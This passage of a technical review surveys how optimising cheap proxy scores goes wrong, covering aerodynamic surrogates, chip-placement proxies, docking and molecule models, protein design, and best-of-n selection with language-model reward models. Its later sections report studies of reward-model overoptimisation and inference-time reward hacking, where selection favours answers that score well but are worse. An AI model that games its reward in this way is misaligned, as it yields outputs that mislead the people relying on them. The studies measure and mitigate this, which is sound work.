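For 720 variables, the theorem requires at least 721 conditions. The wing performed well with five, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because the design might still have been improved at other conditions with almost no loss at those five. Most of the variables also contributed little, since drag at cruise was only 0.6 counts higher with 192 of them.

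Mangano and Martins (2020), in *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization for Subsonic and Supersonic Regimes*, worked on the kind of problem that Drela considered well suited to optimisation. Their supersonic business jet must fly at four different speeds, from Mach 0.44 while descending to Mach 1.45 at cruise, so each tested condition is a real phase of the flight. Their designs had 24 to 74 per cent less drag than a reference wing, depending on the case. Like Drela, they had to set a minimum thickness to stop the upper and lower surfaces from crossing.

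### Learned flow models

Engineers increasingly replace the flow simulation with a surrogate model, usually a neural network trained on earlier simulations. Besides tuning a shape to the tested conditions, the search can then also fail by finding shapes for which the surrogate's prediction is wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found this in many cases, but not all.

The Daedalus problem itself is an exception. *NeuralFoil* (2025) describes a network trained on 7.5 million results from XFoil, a widely used airfoil simulation. Using the network, solving the six-condition problem with 18 shape variables took about seven seconds on a laptop. In XFoil, the resulting airfoil performed about as well as the original DAE-11 and an airfoil optimised directly with XFoil. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) repeated the problem with five search methods in *ShapeBench*, a set of 103 aerodynamic design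 tasks. For the best four designs, the network's drag predictions were within 0.5 per cent of XFoil's.

This shows that the search did not exploit the network's errors, but it could still have exploited XFoil's, because XFoil is also only a simulation. The optimised airfoil had a slight hollow near the front of its lower surface, where Daedalus's thin plastic covering would have lifted off the ribs. The problem statement didn't mention the covering.

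The same network was less reliable when the search maximised the ratio of lift to drag at a single condition. It predicted a ratio of about 360 for the best designs, while XFoil gave 327. That search had many constraints, including one on the network's estimate of its confidence in each prediction. Without the constraints, Fazliani and colleagues report, the search converges on meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700 and a confidence estimate close to zero. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a short landing. Dropping the confidence constraint lowered the predicted value of the quantity being minimised by 17 per cent, but the confidence estimate fell almost to zero.

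Testing more conditions doesn't prevent this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, minimised the average drag of variants of the RAE 2822 at six speeds. Their network predicted this average to within about one count on airfoils not used in training. But in one of the three optimisation problems, it predicted a reduction of 92.9 counts for the designs the search chose, while full simulation gave only 65.4. The error grew as the search went on, and in some runs the true drag began to rise while the predicted drag was still falling, which is overoptimisation. When the search also penalised uncertain predictions, the gap in this problem shrank to about seven counts.

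Small errors can also matter. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), a learned model's drag estimates differed from full simulation by an average of 2.92 counts across the candidates reviewed. Combining the model with a conventional solver reduced the average difference to 0.24 counts, and the final designs from the combined method had 14 counts less drag than those from the learned model alone.

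A gap between prediction and simulation can have causes other than exploitation. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) altered car shapes until a network predicted 30 per cent less drag, but simulations of 20 of the shapes showed a reduction of about 17 per cent. The results differed partly because the network predicted only the drag from air pressure, while the simulations also included friction.

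The clearest failures in *ShapeBench* involve whole vehicles. Four search methods, one of them driven by a language model, arrived at nearly the same car, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.065, compared with about 0.2 for very streamlined production cars. The rear of the car almost touched the ground, and 13 of its 20 shape variables were at their limits. Fazliani and colleagues had no simulation to check the design with, but they think it resulted from errors in the network that predicted its drag. All four methods used that network, so their agreement is not evidence that the design is good.

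Another task was to design a blended-wing aircraft, whose wing and body form one shape. The searches found a stubby design with a predicted drag of about a tenth of the reference aircraft's, which is physically implausible. Fazliani and colleagues then set a minimum slenderness. The predicted drag roughly doubled but was still implausible, because the search had moved to designs at a different set of limits, where the network's predictions were also wrong.

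## Benchmarks that check a cheap score against the final product: chips, molecules and proteins

Fazliani and colleagues had no better check on their implausibly streamlined car than the network that had given it a good score. Chip designers, by contrast, can take a layout through all the remaining design steps and measure the result, although this takes hours and the usual score takes seconds. Drug and protein designers can make some of their candidates and test them in the lab.

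### How software places the parts of a chip

A chip design lists components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that can number in the hundreds of thousands. The others are macros, much larger blocks that usually contain memory. Placement gives every component a position. Design software typically places the macros first and fits the cells around them. It then adds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires.

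The people commissioning a chip want it to be fast and small and to use little power. Its speed depends on slack, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives. If a signal has 2 nanoseconds to get from one part of the circuit to another and takes 2.3, the slack is −0.3 nanoseconds and the chip can't run at the intended speed. Engineers look at the worst negative slack on the chip and at the total of all negative slacks.

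Nobody knows the exact slack until the wires are in place, so most placement programs minimise an estimate of wirelength. To get the half-perimeter wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a connection joins, adds its width to its height, and sums the results over all connections. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle measures 3 by 4 and the estimate is 7. Macro wirelength is the same sum with only the macros included, so a program can compute it before placing any cells.

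### Six AI methods on real circuits

In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well these estimates predict the finished design's performance. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits and takes every layout through to final routing with OpenROAD, a free set of chip design tools. They compared six AI methods with OpenROAD's own placement program. The macro results come from only the eight circuits that contain macros. The table shows three of them.

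| Circuit | Method | Macro wirelength (standard tool = 100) | Total timing violation (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 | Standard tool | 100 | 597 |
| | AutoDMP | 31 | 1,914 |
| | MaskPlace | 165 | 245 |
| dft48 | Standard tool | 100 | 393 |
| | AutoDMP | 36 | 126 |
| | MaskPlace | 187 | 99 |
| swerv_wrapper | Standard tool | 100 | 1,164 |
| | AutoDMP | 68 | 773 |
| | MaskPlace | 191 | 1,306 |

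On ariane133, a processor core with 132 macros, AutoDMP had the lowest macro wirelength of the seven programs and by far the worst timing. MaskPlace had the highest macro wirelength and the best timing. Ranking the seven layouts by macro wirelength gets the timing order wrong for 17 of the 21 pairs.

But low proxy scores did not always come with poor timing. On dft48, AutoDMP's layout had about a third of the standard tool's timing violation, and on swerv_wrapper it had the best total timing while MaskPlace had the worst. Averaged over the eight circuits, AutoDMP's macro wirelength was 30 per cent lower than the standard tool's, but its total violation was 54 per cent higher. On average, none of the six methods improved the worst violation, and two improved the total violation, by about 2 per cent at most.

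One reason is that the estimate counts all connections equally, while the slowest path limits the speed of the whole chip. Suppose a new layout shortens a thousand unimportant wires by 1 micrometre each and lengthens one on the slowest path by 300 micrometres. The estimate improves by 700 micrometres, but the chip gets slower. As with the phone's loudspeaker, the search worsens a quality that the proxy leaves out.

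Later steps in the process also affect the result. The software speeds up slow paths by inserting buffers, small amplifiers that divide a long wire into shorter stretches. Wang and colleagues found that it inserted fewer buffers in AutoDMP's layout of ariane133, which made the chip smaller and saved power but left it slow. The slowest path in that layout was 25 per cent shorter than the slowest path in the layout by ChiPFormer, another of the six methods, but its signal took 4.92 nanoseconds, compared with 4.49 in ChiPFormer's. The proxy's error therefore depends partly on how the software later modifies a layout, which can't be determined from the layout alone.

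Half-perimeter wirelength over all components was a much better proxy for real wirelength. It ranked all seven ariane133 layouts correctly, and the correlation across the benchmark was very strong. However, real wirelength was only weakly related to timing, so the proxy was less useful for designing a fast chip than for shortening its wires.

Even estimated wirelength, the good proxy, may be reliable only when the chip has plenty of free space. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, point out that ChiPBench's layouts use only about 30 per cent of the available area, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in practice. On their own eight circuits, DREAMPlace, a program that directly minimises estimated wirelength, completed only five layouts, each with more than 30,000 breaches of the manufacturing rules. The final wires were 37 to 97 per cent longer than in layouts from Li and colleagues'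 system, which doesn't optimise wirelength. They think the positions with the shortest estimated wires forced the real wires into detours. However, their system also had information that DREAMPlace lacked, because its AI agents revise layouts using results from later design steps.

### A later and better proxy

Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, measured how early a score begins to predict final timing. They ran one placement program with 20 settings on each of ten ChiPBench circuits and took all 200 layouts through to the end. They then compared the rankings at each stage with the final ranking by worst slack, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

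| Score | Average rank correlation with final worst slack | Range over the ten circuits | Time per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 36 seconds |
| Timing estimate before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 5 minutes |
| Timing estimate after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 8 minutes |
| Timing estimate after rough routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 12 minutes |
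| Final timing | 1 | | 3.7 hours |

Rough routing assigns each wire to a corridor without fixing its exact track. It makes the timing estimate far more reliable and takes about a twentieth of the computing time of the full process. The estimate from the previous step, after the clock network is built, has a respectable average correlation with the final result, but it is a poor choice because the correlation was negative on two of the ten circuits.

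Chen and Han then trained a neural network to predict timing after rough routing and used it to guide placement. On five circuits kept out of training, their full method reduced the worst timing violation by 22 per cent and the total by 51 per cent compared with the standard tool, measured after complete routing. They also saw mild overoptimisation. When they adjusted one layout step by step to improve its predicted timing, the true violation fell from 0.82 to 0.76 of the standard tool's over 20 steps. It began to rise after step 22, as the layout became less like the training data, but was only 0.77 after 50 steps.

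*See it to Place it* (2026) defends the use of wirelength, arguing that longer wires have more resistance and capacitance, which slows signals, and that comparing final results would mix up the quality of the macro placement with the effects of later steps. *Order Matters* (2026), which uses a language model to improve the order in which a program places macros, reports lower estimated wirelength and congestion on every ChiPBench design tested, as well as gains after routing. Neither point conflicts with the near-zero correlation, because Chen and Han compared only reasonable layouts from a competent program. Wirelength would still distinguish these from a random layout, which would have long wires and terrible timing. Researchers increasingly report both wirelength and final results, as *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) and *RollPlace* (2026) do.

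### The dispute over Google's chip placement

In 2021, a Google team published a paper in *Nature* on a program trained by reinforcement learning to place macros one at a time. Its reward is the negative of a proxy cost, which is the wirelength plus half the density plus half the congestion, all estimated before routing. The paper reported that the program produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human designers on all key measures. Google later named the program AlphaChip, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the program contributed layouts to three generations of Google's AI chips.

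In a critical review, *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that the program did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as the search goes on. The review drew on two evaluations. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reported one of them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, and have since revised their study extensively.

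*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply by the program's creators, objects that the San Diego group skipped pre-training, in which the program learns from other chips beforehand, used a twentieth of the data collectors, stopped training early and tested on outdated manufacturing technology. It also describes a study inside Google in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by final quality without knowing where each came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the full comparison. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and let it stand with an addendum, though an outside expert withdrew a commentary praising the paper (DatacenterDynamics, *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*).

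For the revised study, Cheng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained model, used about ten times as many data collectors as before, doubled the training and added tests in 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing still reached the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of Google's results by outsiders. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told *Communications of the ACM* that nobody can say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. His criticism seems fair, because the blind study measured the right thing but only Google can check it.

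Much of the dispute is about which program reaches a lower proxy cost, but the revised study gives good reason to doubt that the program with the lower proxy cost makes better chips. These are its results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology.

| Source of layout | Proxy cost | Total timing violation (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,487 |
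| Commercial program | 1.024 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce (an academic program) | 1.151 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 322 |

The layout with the lowest proxy cost has the worst timing, and the human expert's layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing. The proxy ranks 13 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. As with ariane133, this mismatch doesn't appear in every case. On the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, but its timing violation was less than a third of pre-trained AlphaChip's. AlphaChip had better total timing than annealing in five of the nine cases according to the published table (six according to the text), even though annealing usually had the lower proxy cost.

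Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of a single circuit, all with a proxy cost below 1. When they compared two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wires 70 per cent of the time, but better total timing only 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that optimising this proxy is unsound. Goldie and colleagues had called an earlier version of the comparison flawed and pointed out that the correlation was weak but positive.

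The proxy performs better in other comparisons in the revised study. Nine repeated AlphaChip runs on the same circuit make 36 pairs, and the proxy cost orders 31 of them correctly by total timing. For ten annealing runs, it orders 29 of 45 pairs correctly. It is unclear why the proxy does so much better on the nine runs than on the thirty layouts, which came from the same program. All these samples are small, but the worst reversals occur between layouts from different sources, perhaps because human experts and commercial tools take care of things that the proxy doesn't measure.

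### Docking scores and greasy molecules

A drug usually works by binding to a protein in the body. Docking programs try a molecule in many positions within a pocket on the protein's surface and estimate how tightly it would bind. Tight binding is only part of the goal, since a drug must also dissolve, reach the right tissue, avoid affecting other proteins and be possible to make.

Docking scores add up contributions from contacts between atoms, so large molecules have an advantage. If each atom of a well-fitting molecule contributes 0.4 points and each atom of a mediocre one contributes 0.3, a good fit with 25 atoms scores 10, but a mediocre one with 50 atoms scores 15. Oily groups also add many contacts, and the scoring formulas account only roughly for the surrounding water. A search on the docking score alone therefore tends to favour large, oily molecules, which dissolve badly and tend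 to stick to many proteins. *DOCKSTRING* (García-Ortegón et al., 2022), a set of docking benchmarks, addresses this by penalising molecules that don't resemble known drugs.

Docking works better for choosing from a catalogue of molecules that chemists know how to make. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* (2019), Lyu, Wang and colleagues docked 138 million such molecules to a dopamine receptor, then had 549 of them, chosen to span a wide range of scores, made and tested. The share that bound to the receptor fell almost steadily as the scores got worse, so the proxy was informative even among the high scorers, which are the molecules a search would choose from.

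Searching too hard is still a danger when the molecules come from a catalogue. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that the best scores keep improving as libraries grow, but that larger libraries also contain more of the rare molecules that score well only because of faults in the scoring. A search through billions of molecules will rank some of these at the top.

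### Did the search exploit the model, or was the model already wrong?

Chemists also use surrogate models, trained on past experiments, to predict which molecules are active against a target. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) designed a test of whether a search exploits such a model. They split each of three datasets in half and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and a molecule's score is the share of trees that classify it as active.

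- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search maximised its score.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

All three models should perform about equally well, so a molecule that is really active should score highly on each. But as three search programs raised the optimised score, the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model or its training data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

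Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested whether the models gave similar scores before any search. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and scored those molecules with all three models, adding close chemical variants to get smoother estimates. The scores already differed, and the gap between the optimisation model and the data control widened to about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules. For one target, EGFR, the best held-out molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation model and below 0.2 on the data control.

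Next, Langevin and colleagues worked out what control scores to expect if the searches exploited nothing. For each molecule that a search produced, they took held-out molecules with a similar optimised score and drew at random from their control scores. The actual control scores did not fall below the resulting range. Selection on a noisy score can produce a gap between optimised and control scores without any exploitation. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of a hundred designs scored 3.55, but a second score with its own independent error would average only 1.77 for that design.

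The noise is understandable given how few active molecules the datasets contained: 40 of 842, 140 of 667 and 59 of 842. When 40 active molecules are split in half to train two forests, each forest can learn little beyond what its own 20 look like.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the models did agree on held-out molecules. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For the other, they kept one of the original datasets but used larger forests that could not base a vote on a single molecule. In both tasks, the control scores rose along with the optimised score. They also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database. This may have helped, because the held-out molecules resembled the ones the models were trained on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new starting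 molecules from the effect of the models' agreement.

This suggests that much of the gap comes from the model rather than the search. If a gap appears during a search, a team should check whether molecules with the same score show the same gap without any search. If they do, stopping the search early will not improve the model, and the team needs more data or a model that relies less on individual examples. If the gap is larger after the search, the search has found weaknesses in the model that ordinary molecules don't reveal.

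Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their reply doesn't completely rule out that the searches are at fault. Held-out molecules can show what gap to expect only up to the highest score that any of them reaches, so the EGFR comparison has no baseline above 0.6. Even in the new tasks, where all three models agreed, one of the programs produced molecules that chemists would not want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing bonds between sulphur atoms. The control models use the same description of a molecule as the optimisation model and learn from the same kind of data, so they can make the same errors. No one tested any of these molecules in a laboratory.

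### Protein designs in the laboratory

Protein designers often evaluate new designs with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold gives each predicted structure a confidence score. A design looks promising if AlphaFold predicts with high confidence that the protein will fold into the intended shape and attach to its target. The confidence score is a proxy for the true goal, a protein that works in a test tube and eventually in a patient.

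Proteins from early searches that altered sequences to maximise this confidence often failed in the laboratory. Dauparas and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, reported that most proteins from such a search were insoluble, although AlphaFold was confident about them. They kept the shapes and used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble. The search had therefore found reasonable shapes, but its sequences were better at raising AlphaFold's confidence than at producing soluble protein in a living cell.

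The same confidence scores are useful for filtering designs produced by other methods. Bennett and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* that filtering designs with AlphaFold or a similar program raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

Overath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected laboratory results for 3,766 proteins, each designed to bind to one of 15 targets, and found that 11.6 per cent did. They ran all the designs through several structure predictors and compared more than 200 measurements with the outcomes. The best single predictor was an AlphaFold 3 confidence score that focuses on the surface where the two proteins meet. On a measure of how well a ranking places successes near the top, it did 1.4 times as well as the score most designers had been using. A proxy can therefore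 improve considerably when it is based on the part of the design that matters, though even the best one available still ranks many failed designs highly.

*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) describes a method that again searches directly on AlphaFold's output, yet between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs bound, depending on the target. BindCraft has two safeguards that the early searches lacked. A separate network rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target, and the result must also pass a check by a version of AlphaFold that was never trained on pairs of proteins. This check is only partly held out, because the two versions of AlphaFold are closely related. The success rates were measured in the laboratory, so they don't depend on how independent the check was.

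### What a correlation over ordinary designs can show

People usually judge a proxy by its correlation with the true result across the designs they have measured. If those designs have already passed a selection, the correlation will understate how useful the proxy is, as it did among the top scorers in the model with normal errors. The 30 AlphaChip layouts had all passed such a selection, and so had many of the protein designs, because laboratories seldom make a protein that is predicted to fail. Suppose 12 per cent of the designs above a confidence threshold bind, and 1 per cent of those below it. The threshold is then very useful, even if the score can't rank the designs above it. Laboratories can find this out only by making and testing some of the designs below the threshold.

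A high correlation over ordinary designs can mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and Han's network had a rank correlation of 0.77 with true timing on unseen layouts from the same program as its training data. On layouts from a different program, the correlation fell to 0.61. After about 22 steps, the step-by-step search left the region where the network was reliable, and the 0.77 correlation could not have been used to predict where that would happen.

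The dopamine-receptor study avoided both problems by testing molecules at many score levels and reporting the success rate at each. When each test gives only a yes or no, this takes more tests than most projects run. Two rounds of docking against a bacterial enzyme, for example, tested 44 and 1,521 molecules. If the true success rate is 12 per cent, an estimate from 44 tests could easily be off by 10 percentage points, while 1,521 tests bring the margin below 2. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025) ran the larger round and reported in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* that the success rate settled down only after several hundred tests.

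Chips need fewer tests because slack measures how good each layout is, as well as whether it passes. Testing twenty layouts at each of three score levels would take a single machine about nine days, at 3.7 hours per layout.

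## Controlled experiments: language models choosing the best of many answers

Engineers can measure a chip or a protein, but the usual judge of a written answer is a person, and people read too slowly to compare a thousand answers to every question. Developers of language models therefore use a reward model, a language model altered to output a score instead of text. People choose between two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit many thousands of such choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

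1/(1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. With a lead of one point, about 73 per cent of people should choose A, and with a lead of two points, 88 per cent.

Picking the best of n answers by a proxy score, called best-of-n, works well when n is small. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, its system for answering questions by browsing the web, even picking the best of four answers significantly increased human preference for the results. The best-of-64 version outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning.

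### A second model in the place of people

Finding where the benefit ends is much harder, because the differences are small and every value of n needs many fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used one fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a smaller model, the proxy, learned from those labels. The search then selected answers by proxy score, and the researchers checked each winner's gold score.

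The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion, and the model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion. All belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old, but later studies still use the experimental design.

A single pool of N answers is enough to calculate the average result for every n up to N, so the experiment doesn't have to repeat the search for each n. The answer ranked j-th from the bottom of the pool ranks highest in a random draw of n answers with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average result for each n is the sum of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

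Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting distribution, and fitted two curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores zero, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If it peaks at 4 nats (n ≈ 150), a quarter of the peak gain is lost by 9 nats (n ≈ 22,000) and all of it by 16 nats (n ≈ 24 million). The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

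Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores began to fall later. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

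If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The main limitation of these experiments is that the gold model is only a stand-in for people. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. This scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge", though almost anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, which the experiments can't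 detect.

### How much search the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. This maximum grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

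A simple model explains why growth is so slow. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, and if the quality of each answer is independent of the others, they reveal nothing about the rest. The search can then do no better than to pick the best answer among those mentioned. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, this limits the gain to

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that would suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit, and the gain can fall if the search goes on trusting the proxy.

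On the fitted curve, a further improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That figure depends on the exact shape of the curve, and for the smallest proxy, log M fit the data about as well as the square root of log M. The rule for K is also hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real collection of questions. With 300,000 comparisons, the suggested K of about log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8 nats if p is 0.01. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

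### Does the true reward have a single peak?

The 2022 curves are averages over many questions for one family of models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not produce curves of that shape. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possibilities as n grows: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

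In their toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the percentile rank of the proxy score. The reward is highest for answers around the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. If the best possible answer is worth 1, the answer with the highest proxy score out of n is worth an average of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. Choosing from only 12 or 13 answers would therefore work well with this proxy, even though its top scores are useless.

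The curve can turn twice, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it turns at most once, whatever the true reward. Suppose that answers are wrong in the bottom half of the ranking, right from the 50th to the 90th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.9th, and right in the top 0.1 per cent. The winner is then right 40 per cent of the time at n = 1, 61 per cent at n = 3, 5 per cent at n = 45 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000, so the curve turns down and then up again.

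Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that does hold. The best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than a plot of the average true reward at each percentile of the proxy. A single peak is therefore certain only if that plot rises and then falls.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a tuning method called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n at which adding another candidate would not change the average true reward. In the example with two turns, n = 45 also meets this condition, although it is the worst choice available.

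### Softer selection

A developer can also keep all n candidates and select among them less strictly, instead of lowering n. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers that score 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. When scores are converted to percentiles, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score.

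Their first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. For the proxy, they copied the true score but reversed the order of the top-scoring summaries. Even with only the top 5 per cent reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10 per cent better than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. This measure of performance was based on how often the chosen summary clearly beat a random one.

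The second experiment was closer to practice. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The gold model was AlpacaRM, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained the proxies, which had 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were random. Where the gold score rose and then fell under plain best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level.

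The gain over plain best-of-n is large if the developer would otherwise have set n far too high, and close to zero if n was already right. In some runs, the gold score fell from the start, so the best policy was to pick an answer at random. In a few, the gold score fell or stayed flat, then rose at large n.

Results were less favourable in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions at four selection strengths, running each of 60 cases ten times. No single strength was best for both finishing the task safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

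### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tries to identify which high scores are unreliable, whereas softer selection treats them all alike. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers from the language model. The network tends to predict poorly on unusual answers, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires questions and sample answers, but not labels showing which answers are correct.

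Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote up to 512 answers per question. The tasks were GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning problems). The true score was whether the final answer was correct. The small network was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

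| Task | Reward model alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2 and 15.5 per cent on GSM8K. The second figure compares caution at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. If both use n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13 per cent. The gain over plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is 3.3 points, so most of the benefit comes from not having to know when to stop increasing n. They write that accuracy keeps rising with n, but their table shows a decline of 1.5 points.

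On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so the penalty was compensating for a reward model that made the results worse overall.

Format may explain part of the effect. In one example, the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 a long, wrong solution that also broke the instructions on how to present the final number. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th place to first. An answer in an unusual format is easy to recognise as unfamiliar, but a wrong answer in the standard format might not be.

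Larger versions of the small network predicted the reward model's signals more accurately but led to slightly worse choices of answer, apparently because they also predicted the signals well on unusual answers. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's signals with those of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent.

### Testing only the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues check the proxy for problems before the search begins. They examine only the top-scoring answers, because when the best of n = 64 answers is chosen, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1 per cent by proxy score. Their statistic, tail excess, is the share of correct answers among the top scorers minus the share among all answers. If it is negative, the top scorers are correct less often than answers picked at random.

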